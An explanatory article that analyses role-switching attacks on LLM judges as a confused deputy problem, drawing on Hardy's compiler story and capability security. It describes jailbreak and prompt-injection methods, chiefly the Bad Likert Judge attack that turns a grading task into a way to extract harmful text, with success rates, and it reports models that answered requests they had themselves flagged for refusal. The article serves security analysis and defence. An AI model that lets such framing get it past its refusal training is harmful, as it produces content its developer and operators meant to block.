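# Role-switching attacks as a confused deputy problem in language model safety

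## Language models as judges and as writers

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next, adds one to the text, and repeats until it produces a token that marks the end. The output depends on the prompt, which is all the text the model is given, and on the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and fixed while the model is in use.

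People use language models to write text, such as an email or a piece of code, and to judge existing text, for example to decide whether an answer is right, whether a message is dangerous, or which of two replies is better. Some attacks start by asking a model to judge and end with it writing the harmful text it was supposed to assess.

### One stream of text, divided by tags

A chatbot's screen shows separate messages, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. As Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, this sequence contains every message, reply and tool result in the conversation, and formatting rules called the chat template mark where each message begins and ends. A word just after the opening marker gives the message's role, meaning the kind of source it came from. Each message has exactly one role (*A Language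 for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts*, 2026), and chat systems generally use four.

| Role | What it contains | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Instructions from whoever built the application, such as a persona, limits on behaviour and descriptions of tools | Follow it ahead of everything else in the prompt |
| User | Requests and other input from the person using the application | Respond to it, within the limits the system message sets |
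| Assistant | The model's own earlier replies | Continue from it |
| Tool | Outside material, such as web pages and search results | Use it as information and do not obey it |

Models that reason before they answer have another part for that reasoning. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that different model families use entirely different token sequences as tags for the same role.

The markers between messages are special tokens, which are reserved entries in the model's vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters, closer to punctuation than to words. Only the chat template can insert them. If a user types something that looks like a marker, the software splits it into ordinary text tokens. A model can therefore always work out who wrote a passage by finding the last genuine marker before it and reading the role that follows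 that marker. Edelman and colleagues point out that a two-layer network could do this.

Large models do not reliably use role tags to identify a text's source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the source largely from how the text sounds, even when its tag indicates a different one. Models learn to heed tags, more or less well, but tags do not isolate the text they label. A model processes the text under every tag together, so words in a tool result can affect the reply just as words in a system message can.

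Developers also train models to rank the roles in an order called the instruction hierarchy. When instructions conflict, those from the application's builder should override the user's, and the user's should override anything in a tool result. OpenAI publishes its version, which gives tool messages "no authority", according to Gros and Gleave (2026) in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. Many other providers publish no hierarchy but accept messages in OpenAI's format, and Gros and Gleave think people who build on those models might reasonably assume the same order applies.

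### Refusal training

The hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help building a weapon, even when nothing in the prompt forbids them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad evidence review published in February, describes the main methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. In adversarial training, developers construct attacks that make the model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. The review calls adversarial training "almost ubiquitously used" on state-of-the-art models, but says its weakness is that developers need specific examples of failure to train against and attackers keep finding new ones. A single crowd-sourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading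 models.

Refusal training changes how a model tends to respond to certain kinds of request. Developers try separately to remove the knowledge behind the answers, by filtering the training data or by "unlearning" methods that suppress particular abilities, with mixed results so far. A model that refuses to write something may therefore still be able to write it. A model could not judge dangerous text if it refused whenever such text appeared in the prompt, so its training has to let it read and assess material that it should not produce on request.

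### Two jobs for the same weights

A language model in the evaluator role reads a text and returns a verdict on it in the form of a label, a score or a preference. In the generator role, the model writes new text for whoever asked. These two roles describe what the model is there to do, whereas a message role such as "user" or "tool" labels where a piece of text came from.

A change of prompt is enough to switch a language model between the generator and evaluator roles, without retraining or replacing it. In a harmless example from school arithmetic, three pencils cost 60 cents and the problem asks for the price of seven. A model asked to solve the problem is in the generator role, and it writes that one pencil costs 20 cents and seven cost 140. The same model is in the evaluator role when it is given the problem, the reference answer of 140 cents and a pupil's answer of 120 cents, and is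 asked whether the pupil is right. It then returns "incorrect".

Gros and Gleave used a grading task of this sort, with problems from a well-known set of grade-school mathematics questions. Their judges were general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which people also use to write. In their simplest setup, the grading instructions, the question, the reference answer and the pupil's answer all went into one user message, so the sentence that made the model a judge had the same tag as the text it was judging.

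There is a compact way to write this down. Almasoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judging model as a function:

R = P<sub>θ</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>, C)

Here X<sub>n</sub> stands for the n texts to be judged, C for the context (the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some worked examples) and R for the result. With n = 1 the model assesses one text, with n = 2 it compares a pair, and with larger n it ranks a list. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed during judging, whether the model is general or has had extra training for the task. P<sub>θ</sub> acts as a judge because of C, which is text in the prompt, and the same P<sub>θ</sub> can write a poem when given a different C.

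The result R can also include an explanation in ordinary language, which makes the boundary between the roles less sharp than the definitions suggest. A judge generates tokens even for a one-word verdict, and it writes whole paragraphs when it explains itself. A grader that explains the pupil's mistake will probably write out the correct sum, and a judge that explains why a message is dangerous has to write something about the danger. Both roles involve writing, but they differ in whether the text serves as an assessment or as the thing somebody wanted.

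### Where judging models are in use

A safety classifier is a program whose output determines whether text is allowed or blocked. It can check what a user sends to a model, what the model sends back, or both. A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe.

According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers run on every request to its recent models Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. By default, Anthropic's own applications usually send a blocked request to a less capable model, which answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes these classifiers as "smaller automated AI systems" that work alongside the main model's own training to decline dangerous requests.

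*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) cites figures showing that an earlier system that used such checks added 23% to the computation needed and refused 0.38% of real traffic, enough to limit its use. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that tools for monitoring and filtering a running model are "widely used", and that developers are increasingly deploying safety-trained models with input and output filters. It gives no percentage, and notes that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

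The other use is in training, where a model called a reward judge gives verdicts that serve as the training signal for another model, or for itself. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often supply one by checking the final number or running the code, but no such program can check whether an explanation is good or advice is sensible. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes the usual replacement, in which a language model scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

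Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the arithmetic. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

r(x, y) = Σ w<sub>k</sub> · s(c<sub>k</sub>, x, y)

where c<sub>k</sub> is the k-th criterion, s is the score the answer gets on it and w<sub>k</sub> is its weight. If accuracy has weight 2 and clarity has weight 1, an answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity earns 2.5. Training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. No single verdict of a reward judge releases or blocks anything. Its effect comes from many verdicts together, and it shows up later, in how the trained model behaves. A judge can also be useful in one sense and not in another: *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that finer-grained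 ratings often improved the results of training without consistently making the judgements more accurate.

Safety classifiers are documented and in everyday use, but it is harder to say how common reward judges are. They are well established in published research. Shan and Shao's main table covers nineteen methods that train models with explicit criteria, fifteen of them dated 2026, although some of the nineteen use a purpose-built scoring model instead of a prompted judge. In the studies that *Judging the Judges* reviews, the judge is usually a single model that the researchers treat as a fixed detail of the set-up. Much less is known about practice inside the leading companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says of a related practice, using AI to help people evaluate answers to complex tasks, that its extent in the training of the most advanced models "is not publicly known".

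### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and how to count them

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as an email or a web page, that the model follows against the wishes of the party it serves. The attacker in a prompt injection is usually an outsider rather than the user, who is often the victim.

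Researchers use "prompt injection" in different ways. Ye and colleagues apply it to any text that takes on the authority of a more trusted role, so they count some jailbreaks as injections, such as a user message that imitates a system message.

An attacker can make a judging model fail in two ways. In verdict manipulation, the model continues to judge but returns the wrong verdict. In a role-switching attack, the attacker moves the model from the evaluator role to the generator role, so that it writes what it was meant to judge. Researchers have measured several role-switching attacks.

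The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as producing the forbidden output. In studies of verdict manipulation, an attempt succeeds if the verdict favours the attacker. The evaluator may be a person but is often another judging model.

These percentages need careful reading because researchers count successes differently. On one of their tasks, Gros and Gleave counted an attack as successful if the judge scored it at least 5 out of 10, and a stricter threshold would have produced lower rates. The number of attempts also affects the rate. Some developers report success within ten attempts, and if each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, about 65% of ten-attempt series would include at least one.

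A baseline can also change how a result should be interpreted. Edelman and colleagues hid instructions in tool results and found that Claude Opus 5 followed them 29.7% of the time. When the user asked for the same tasks directly, the model carried them out 28.6% of the time. The 29.7% rate is therefore not evidence of resistance, because the model was no less likely to do the tasks when the instructions were hidden in a tool result.

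### A question of permission

Suppose the owner of a message board uses a language model to screen posts. The model's developer trained it to refuse to write certain things. The owner gave it a narrower job, which included permission to read any post, however nasty, and comment on it. A stranger submits a post containing harmful material and gets the model to write a new version that is longer and more useful than the original. The owner wanted only a verdict, the developer had trained the model not to write such text, and the stranger had no right to it. This resembles what computer security has since 1988 called the confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. The question here is whose permission the model used when the attacker led it to write what it was supposed to judge.

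## The confused deputy problem in computer security

The confused deputy problem takes its name from Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had lost some billing records about eleven years earlier. Hardy calls the account "nearly true", with inessential details changed. A deputy is a program that acts for other parties, its principals, and also holds authority of its own. Hardy's deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run.

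### Hardy's compiler

The compiler was a file named FORT in a directory named SYSX. Customers ran it on their own code and could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also set it up to count which language features people used and write these statistics to STAT, another file in SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license" so that the operating system would let it write to files in its home directory, SYSX.

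Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file named BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, the operating system opened it. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

Every part of the system had followed its rules. Hardy says the code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, and became wrong when somebody added the licence for a different purpose. To notice this in advance, the staff would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file, and even then it would not have been clear what to change.

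Hardy traces the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its licence. The compiler "serves two masters", Hardy writes, and "has no way to keep them apart". It should have used the licence to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler could not specify which authority to use, and the licence alone was enough to open BILL.

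### The repairs Hardy rejected

Each way of making the compiler check the file name has a flaw. Refusing names outside the customer's own directory would block customers who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. The programmers could not have written a rule against names in SYSX because the directory did not have that name at the time, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. A check for BILL alone would miss other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy adds that STAT also needs protection. Moving the billing records or limiting the licence to the statistics file would therefore not be enough, because a customer could still name STAT and destroy the statistics.

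Tymshare had also been adding clauses to the operating system's rules about who could open what. Each new permission opened holes in programs that had been secure, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Tymshare responded by adding a system call, which is a request that a program sends to the operating system. The new call let a program "switch hats", choosing which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could now ask to open the debugging file on the customer's authority, and a request for BILL would fail. This fixed the original case, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and programs held other kinds of authority besides access to files. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the call, and it required changes in many parts of the system. It also worked only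 where a programmer had remembered to use it.

### Access control lists and capabilities

Most operating systems decide who may use a file with an access control list, which is attached to the file and names the parties allowed to use it and what each may do. Hardy left readers to show, as an exercise, that such lists do not solve the problem. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains why, starting from a table called an access matrix. The table below shows the matrix for Hardy's story.

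| | STAT | BILL | Customer's output file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | no access | no access | write |
| Compiler | write | write | write |

Each column is the access control list for one file. The compiler's row has three "write" entries, but the table doesn't record whom each one serves. The first serves Tymshare, the second serves no one, and the third serves the customer.

Permissions of this kind are ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues define as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to doors that have no keys and open by themselves for the right people. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks for a file by name without presenting a credential, and the system grants or refuses access.

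A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a thing and permits its use. A program cannot make one by writing out a file name. It has to receive the capability from an existing holder or create the thing itself. Miller and colleagues describe two properties of systems built on such references. The first, "no designation without authority", means that any way of pointing to a resource also gives permission to use it. The second, "no ambient authority", means that a program must select the permission it is using. The first property guarantees the second, since a program that picks out a file with a capability has also picked the permission.

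Hardy's solution reworks the compiler along these lines. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability to STAT. A customer who wants debugging output opens a file and gives the compiler a capability to it. The compiler writes statistics through the first capability and debugging output through the second. A customer can't have BILL overwritten without supplying a capability to it, which the customer doesn't have. Typing the file's name has no effect, because the compiler never turns a name into a file. The customer's capability both identifies the output file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler also no longer needs a licence for the whole directory, so it has no access to BILL.

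A set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, shows how to get much the same effect in ordinary Unix. When a Unix program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a handle that other programs cannot guess and that allows reading, writing or both. In the slides, a small launcher with little authority opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. If the launcher cannot write to the billing file, the attack fails before the compiler starts.

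Later writers often simplify the story by saying that the compiler has permission to write to BILL because it records customers' charges there. This version is harder to fix because the compiler needs that permission. Miller and colleagues explain a solution by comparing permissions to keys. The compiler has its own key to BILL for recording charges, and the customer gives it another key for writing the debugging output. This is safe as long as the compiler uses each key only for its intended purpose. If it tried every key until one opened the output file, it would be as vulnerable as before.

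### More than two parties

Tyler Close's *ACLs Don't* (2009), a report from HP Laboratories, generalizes the point, arguing that access control lists cannot give correct decisions in interactions with more than two principals because "required information is not retained across message sends". At Tymshare, the customer sent a file name to the compiler, which passed it to the operating system without any record of where it had come from. The operating system could therefore establish only that the compiler was allowed to write to BILL, not whether this write should go ahead.

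The designers of Java and Microsoft's .NET tried to recover the missing information through stack inspection, which Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann describe in *Beyond Stack Inspection* as a check that all the code responsible for a sensitive action has enough authority to perform it. This check would have stopped the write to BILL because the customer lacked permission. It would also have stopped the write to STAT for the same reason, unless the compiler could take sole responsibility for that write, which again amounts to switching between the customer's authority and its own. Pistoia and colleagues also report that earlier research found flaws in the model. One weakness is that the stack lists only the calls still in progress, so untrusted code that has finished running can leave a value behind without appearing in the check.

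Close's report also says that the same error makes cross-site request forgery possible. This attack on websites relies on cookies, which the internet standard that defines them describes as state that servers store in a user's browser (Barth, 2011). Suppose a customer logs in to a bank's website. The bank stores a cookie in the customer's browser, and the browser sends it back with every later request so the bank recognises the customer. The customer then opens a page that an attacker controls, and that page makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer money. The browser attaches the cookie as usual, so the bank carries out the transfer even though the attacker never sees the cookie.

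Here the browser is the deputy. The attacker specifies the action, the customer's login supplies the permission, and the browser combines them only when it sends the request. Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues describe these attacks as exploiting ambient authority in browsers. In the capability solution described by Jagadeesan, Pitcher and Riely (2012), whoever starts a request supplies the capability needed to complete it. A bank can approximate this by putting a long random string in its own transfer forms and rejecting any transfer without it. The attacker's page cannot supply the string, so the cookie alone is no longer enough to authorize a transfer.

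Web engineers disagreed about whether to adopt this principle or patch their existing systems. One patch was the Origin header, in which the browser reports the site that a request came from. On a standards mailing list in December 2009, Mark Miller (2009) objected that it "merely moves the original problem around without solving anything". Maciej Stachowiak of Apple doubted that the literature Miller cited had settled how to design secure systems. Stachowiak described two schools of thought in a message that Close (2009) answered. One wanted to push developers towards capabilities by refusing to extend cookies and origins, and the other wanted to build on the model that the web was probably stuck with.

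Browser makers kept extending the existing model. In *Same-site Cookies* (2016), West and Goodwin, who worked at Google and Mozilla, proposed a setting that lets a site ask browsers not to send a cookie with requests that start on other sites. This setting makes a permission depend partly on where the request came from, which is some of the information that ordinary cookies lose. The paper claimed only "some protection" against forgery.

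### Older objections to capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished*, published six years before Close's report, disputes earlier critics' claim that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent. The critics reasoned that the columns of an access matrix contain the same information as its rows. Miller and colleagues reply that the matrix is a snapshot, which omits how permissions change over time and how a program refers to a file. With access control lists, the entries are stored with the file and refer to programs, so a program needs a separate name for the file, and the customer at Tymshare exploited that separation.

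Most capability systems can limit the spread of capabilities, although other critics said that a holder can always pass them on. In these systems, a program can send a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach, so if Alice has no capability to reach Bob, directly or through others, she cannot pass anything to him. A well-known 1984 argument that the spread cannot be stopped assumed that programs could write capabilities anywhere they could write data, but most capability systems keep the two apart.

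The remaining objection was that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues accept this but offer a workaround. If Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to a file, she gives him a capability to a small forwarding program that passes his requests on to the file, and she keeps the ability to turn the program off. When she does, Bob still holds his capability but can no longer use it to reach the file.

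These replies did not persuade everyone. In a mailing list message that shares the paper's title, *Capability Myths Demolished*, Rob Meijer (2015) quotes the security researcher Peter Gutmann, who compared the paper to an imaginary "Communism Myths Demolished". Gutmann complained that one can defend almost anything with carefully chosen examples and solutions that need not work in practice. Hardy does report that, in practice, systems built on capabilities performed excellently and were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists, but Hardy was an architect at the company behind one of them, KeyKOS. Hardy also warned that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

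### A formal definition

For a long time, the argument that capabilities prevent confused deputies was mostly informal. In a 2019 mailing list discussion, *Testing for a confused deputy vulnerability*, Miller remarked that most formal models of access control "cannot even talk about" the problem. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) provide an exception in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, giving what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks.

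Researchers built a small programming language in which every memory location has an owner and owners are ordered by trust. Code may write to a location only if it runs with at least the owner's level of trust. They enforced this rule in two ways. The access control version checks permission when code writes, while the capability version prevents code from obtaining any reference it may not write through.

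To test a program, they let an attacker insert code at one point and list the locations that the attacker wants to change. Write F(a, r) for the final contents of location r when the attacker inserts code a, and G(a, r) for the final contents when the attacker runs a alone, without the deputy. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every a and every listed r, at least one of these conditions holds:

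- F(a′, r) = F(a, r) for every other piece of attacker code a′, so the attacker has no control over what ends up in r.
- G(b, r) = F(a, r) for some piece of attacker code b, so the attacker could have written the same contents without help.

Tymshare's compiler fails this test because the customer's request affected the contents of BILL, a file the customer could not have written to directly.

Hardy's attack fails under the capability rules because the attacker can never get a reference to BILL. But Rajani and colleagues found other attacks that capabilities do not stop, and tested two further defences based on provenance, that is, on tracking where each value came from.

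| What the attacker controls | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Tracking all influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which location the deputy writes to (Hardy's case) | not stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped |
| The value the deputy writes to a protected location | not stopped | not stopped | stopped | stopped |
| A condition that decides which of two values the deputy writes | not stopped | not stopped | not stopped | stopped |
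| A value the deputy writes through a privileged reference already in memory | not stopped | not stopped | stopped | stopped |

In the last three rows, the deputy already has the capability it uses, and the attacker only influences what the deputy does with it. Rajani and colleagues give the example of a web server that passes a visitor's input to a protected database. The server is supposed to write to the database and has permission to, but the visitor's input can corrupt the database. In the researchers' language, capabilities prevent every attack only if privileged code and the starting memory contain no references to the locations under threat. They say this restriction would make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

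The provenance defences label each value with the least trusted source that affected it, and block writes to protected locations if the label is too low. Tracking only copied values has much less overhead but misses cases where one value affects another through a condition. Tracking all influence stopped every attack without restricting the program, although *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) points out that this guarantee holds within the miniature language. Tracking all influence is also stricter than necessary, and halts two of the example programs that involve no attacker.

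Any definition must also allow for legitimate influence. Customers routinely affect the billing file, for example, because a customer who compiles a longer program may owe more. Rajani and colleagues let the programmer mark code that allows such influence as "endorsed", which exempts it from the test, so someone has to decide in advance which influence is acceptable.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the confused deputy without such an exemption. Under its definition, a confused deputy occurs when a user lacks some privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a consequence. Hardy's compiler meets all four conditions when it overwrites BILL, but also whenever it records statistics in STAT, as Tymshare intended. A definition based only on who holds which permission cannot distinguish these two cases. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent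 Security* (2026) uses a similar mismatch of permissions to define the problem for language model agents.

*Type-Confusion Security* (2026) has programmers state how trusted a caller must be to use each function. It defines an attack as a call to a trusted function from a context less trusted than the function requires, and proves that programs that pass its automatic checks are free of such attacks. The proof takes the programmers' statements as given, so people again decide what to allow.

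### Deputies that hold the right capability

People who build capability systems often use a narrower definition. Alan Karp (2026) wrote in *Confused deputy*, a July mailing list exchange, that a confused deputy "uses its permissions on a resource designated by somebody else". The web server would not meet this definition, because only its owner chose the database. Douglas Crockford gave the example of a deputy that hands over its private key because someone asks for it, and Karp replied that this was not a confused deputy either. Miller added that the attack "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". The compiler at Tymshare was not mistaken about anything, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using.

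Karp asked whether anyone had proved that confused deputies are impossible in a capability system. William Leslie answered that they are possible, because a programmer can store a deputy's capabilities in a table and let clients choose one. The client then chooses which of the deputy's permissions is used, as at Tymshare. Miller summarised the 2003 argument as the claim that a deputy is safe if it uses only capabilities to designate resources. Miller called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies do not meet, though most of them are not vulnerable.

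*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) accepts that capabilities handle the classical case of a single request. But a program that carries out many steps may hold authority from several unrelated sources at once, and can use one party's authority for work that another party started.

Capabilities also do not protect a deputy that someone has deceived about the task itself. Suppose a company gives a payment program a capability to its bank account for paying suppliers, and a fraudster submits a forged invoice. The program uses the right capability for its intended purpose but sends the money to the fraudster. The company could limit the loss by capping the payments that the capability allows, but the program would have to detect the forgery to refuse the payment.

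## Attacks that turn a judging model into a writing one

Researchers have measured role-switching attacks on ordinary chat models that users asked to grade harmful material and on guard models that developers trained to judge.

### What counts as a role-switching attack

An attack belongs in this category if the model was assigned to judge text and the attacker's input leads it to write new text of the kind it was supposed to judge. A safety judge that writes a poem instead has also left the evaluator role, but it hasn't written the kind of text it was supposed to detect.

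A judge's explanation can contain some harmful content, so one practical test is to delete the verdict and the reasons for it from the output. If an attacker could use what is left, the model has acted as a generator, even if its label was correct.

Several other failures look similar.

| Failure | Model's job at the start | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Persona role-play | Writing | Harmful text, in the voice of a character |
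| Missed harmful text | Judging | A wrong verdict, through the model's own error |
| Verdict manipulation | Judging | A wrong verdict that the attacker caused |
| Role-switching attack | Judging | Harmful text of the kind it was meant to judge |

In persona role-play, the attacker asks the model to speak as someone who has no rules. The model is writing from the beginning, so it doesn't switch from judging to writing. But a role-switching attack can also use a persona to make a judging model stop judging.

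Verdict manipulation leaves the model in the evaluator role. *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, by Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an automated tool that searches for inputs that make judging models approve content that breaks the rules. Such a judge lets harmful text through, but someone else has to write it. The same is true of a classifier that misses harmful text by mistake.

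Al Masoud and colleagues sort research on the security of judging models by the judge's role, and separate attacks on a judge from attacks carried out through one. A role-switching attack is both, since the attacker manipulates the judge to use it as a tool.

*Involuntary Jailbreak* (Guo, Li and Kankanhalli, 2025) found that leading models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often labelled a question as one to refuse and answered it in the same output, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted. This well-known result falls just outside the definition because the models were writing throughout and labelling their own work, so they did not switch from judging to writing.

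### Bad Likert Judge

Unit 42's *Bad Likert Judge*, published in December 2024, describes the most thoroughly measured role-switching attack. The name refers to the Likert scale, on which survey respondents rate how strongly they agree with a statement. In the attack, a user asks a chat model to grade text for harmfulness, then leads it to write the kind of text it was supposed to grade.

The researchers tried the attack on six leading models, which they did not name, using 1,440 cases in eight categories. Seven categories covered harmful content: hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual material, indiscriminate weapons, illegal activities and malware. The eighth was system prompt leakage, in which a model reveals the confidential instructions it received from the application's builder. As a baseline, they first sent every request directly.

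Another language model decided whether each reply was harmful enough to count as a success. The researchers acknowledge that this evaluator worked similarly to their attack, since it too was a model prompted to grade harmful text. When they checked it against replies that people had scored, it was 85% accurate. Of the replies it labeled successful, 85% were, and it found 83% of the real successes. These errors nearly cancel out in the total. If the evaluator reported 100 successes, about 85 would be genuine and it would have missed about 17 others, so the true number would be about 102. This estimate holds only if the replies in the check resembled those in the experiment.

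Later research gives more reason for caution about relying on one evaluator, although Gao (2026) notes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that almost every jailbreak paper takes its success rate from an automated judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks in languages with little training data. A keyword check put their success rate at 96.0%, while a language model with detailed scoring instructions put it at 2.7%. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five judges from different model families and required at least four to agree. This panel confirmed between 15.5% and 93.8% of the successes that a single scorer had flagged, depending on the attack and the target model. Unit 42's evaluator had at least passed a check against human scores, but a stricter panel might well have reported lower rates.

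### Correcting the averages

Unit 42's article contains two averages that cannot both be right. Its text gives the six models' success rates under attack as 81, 72, 73, 74, 32 and 77%, which average about 68%. It also says that the attack raised success by more than 75 percentage points on average, which would put the average rate under attack above 75%.

System prompt leakage probably explains the mismatch. Five of the six models never leaked their system prompts, and those zeros lower the averages in the text. The article's main chart seems to leave this category out. The table below also omits it and weights the other seven categories equally, using the figures in the text. The baseline for Model 6 comes from the chart.

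| Model | Average in the text, eight categories | With the attack, seven categories | Direct requests, seven categories | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 78% | 0% | 78 |
| 2 | 72% | 82% | 1% | 81 |
| 3 | 73% | 83% | 4% | 80 |
| 4 | 74% | 85% | 3% | 82 |
| 5 | 32% | 37% | 6% | 31 |
| 6 | 77% | 88% | 59% | 29 |

The recalculated rates for Models 1 and 6 are within a point of the chart's 77.7% and 87.6%. Across all six models, the mean success rate is about 75.5% with the attack and 12% without it, an average rise of about 63 points. The figure of 75 therefore seems to be the success rate with the attack rather than the increase, which the article's own summary gives as "more than 60%".

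The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Model 6 had the smallest rise because it already produced harmful text in response to 59% of direct requests. Model 5 was the most resistant overall, but the attack succeeded on it in 93% of hate speech cases, compared with 11% of cases about illegal activities.

System prompt leakage was the only category where the attack usually failed. Model 1 went from 0% to 100%, but the other five models stayed at 0% and gave replies too generic to reveal anything. Leaking a system prompt differs from the other tasks because the model has to reproduce one particular text from its own context, whereas it can write a hateful message in many ways.

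### The effect of content filters

Those results came from the models alone. Unit 42 then repeated the test with content filters, separate classifiers that check the prompt and the reply. The researchers turned on every filter available through the services they used, at the strongest setting.

According to the article, the filters reduced the attack success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points. This cannot be right either, because attacks on even the most vulnerable model succeeded only 87.6% of the time. SC Media's *New LLM jailbreak uses models’ evaluation skills against them* reported the figure as a reduction of 89.2%, which is possible. If the original rate was about 75.5%, a relative reduction of that size would leave about 8%.

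The filters could block the attacker's messages before the chat model saw them, or block the harmful text after the model wrote it, without keeping the model in the evaluator role. Unit 42 does not report how often each of these happened, or how many harmless requests the same settings would have blocked. An owner who needs to keep false alarms low might have to choose settings that give less protection.

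### Tests on later models and products

Unit 42 also tried the attack on consumer services. Its *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* covers 17 chatbots and writing tools, with results current to 10 November 2024. For each type of harmful output, the researchers wrote five prompts per strategy, sent each one five times to every product, and checked the replies by hand.

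Bad Likert Judge succeeded in 45.9% of attempts to get harmful content from the products, well below its rate in the six-model test. The products may have had their own filters, many may have used different models, and the human checkers may have been stricter than the automated evaluator. The study cannot separate these explanations.

For comparison, Crescendo, which gradually moves a conversation towards a forbidden subject without setting up a grading task, succeeded in 43.2% of attempts. Persona role-play succeeded in 48.5% to 69.9%, depending on the type of content, and requests placed inside a story in 52.1% to 73.9%. An older, widely known persona succeeded in fewer than 10% of attempts. In these products, a grading task was one of several effective disguises, and hardly more effective than a gradual conversation.

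The comparison also matters for the six-model study, where the baseline was a direct request and the attack took several messages. Some of the 63-point rise may come from the extra messages and chances to succeed. Repetition alone can have a large effect. When Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 replies to each unchanged request, the success rate was 50%, as scored by their language model evaluator. A better control for Bad Likert Judge would have been a conversation of the same length about the same subject, without the grading task.

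In January 2025, Unit 42 reported in *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek* that the attack had worked on a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The article shows examples of the output but gives no success rate.

Nobody appears to have published a success rate for Bad Likert Judge on the leading models released since the 2024 tests, so the figures from those tests are best treated as historical. Tests of other attacks give some indirect guidance. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten large models with an adaptive attack that unfolds over several messages. The attack succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases on six of the models and in 42% to 78% on the other four. For one model design, turning on extended reasoning reduced the rate from 97% to 42%.

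*ADVERSA* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in five conversations each. Attacks succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three of them in the first round, before the attacker had any reply to build on. The sample is small, and Gemini faced fewer attacks than the others because the attacking model refused to write some of them. Recent models could still be jailbroken, but neither study shows whether a grading task would help an attacker today.

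### Guard models that answered the prompt

Unit 42's experiments used general-purpose text-generation models that were given a grading task for a single conversation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found a related failure in models built specifically for judging.

Young tested ten publicly available guard models, including some from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba. Each received the same 1,445 prompts once, with instructions to classify them. The prompts included published jailbreaks or harmful requests, harmless conversations, and 145 new prompts written for the study, most of which presented a harmful request as ordinary professional work. The guards should have flagged 935 of the prompts and allowed the other 510.

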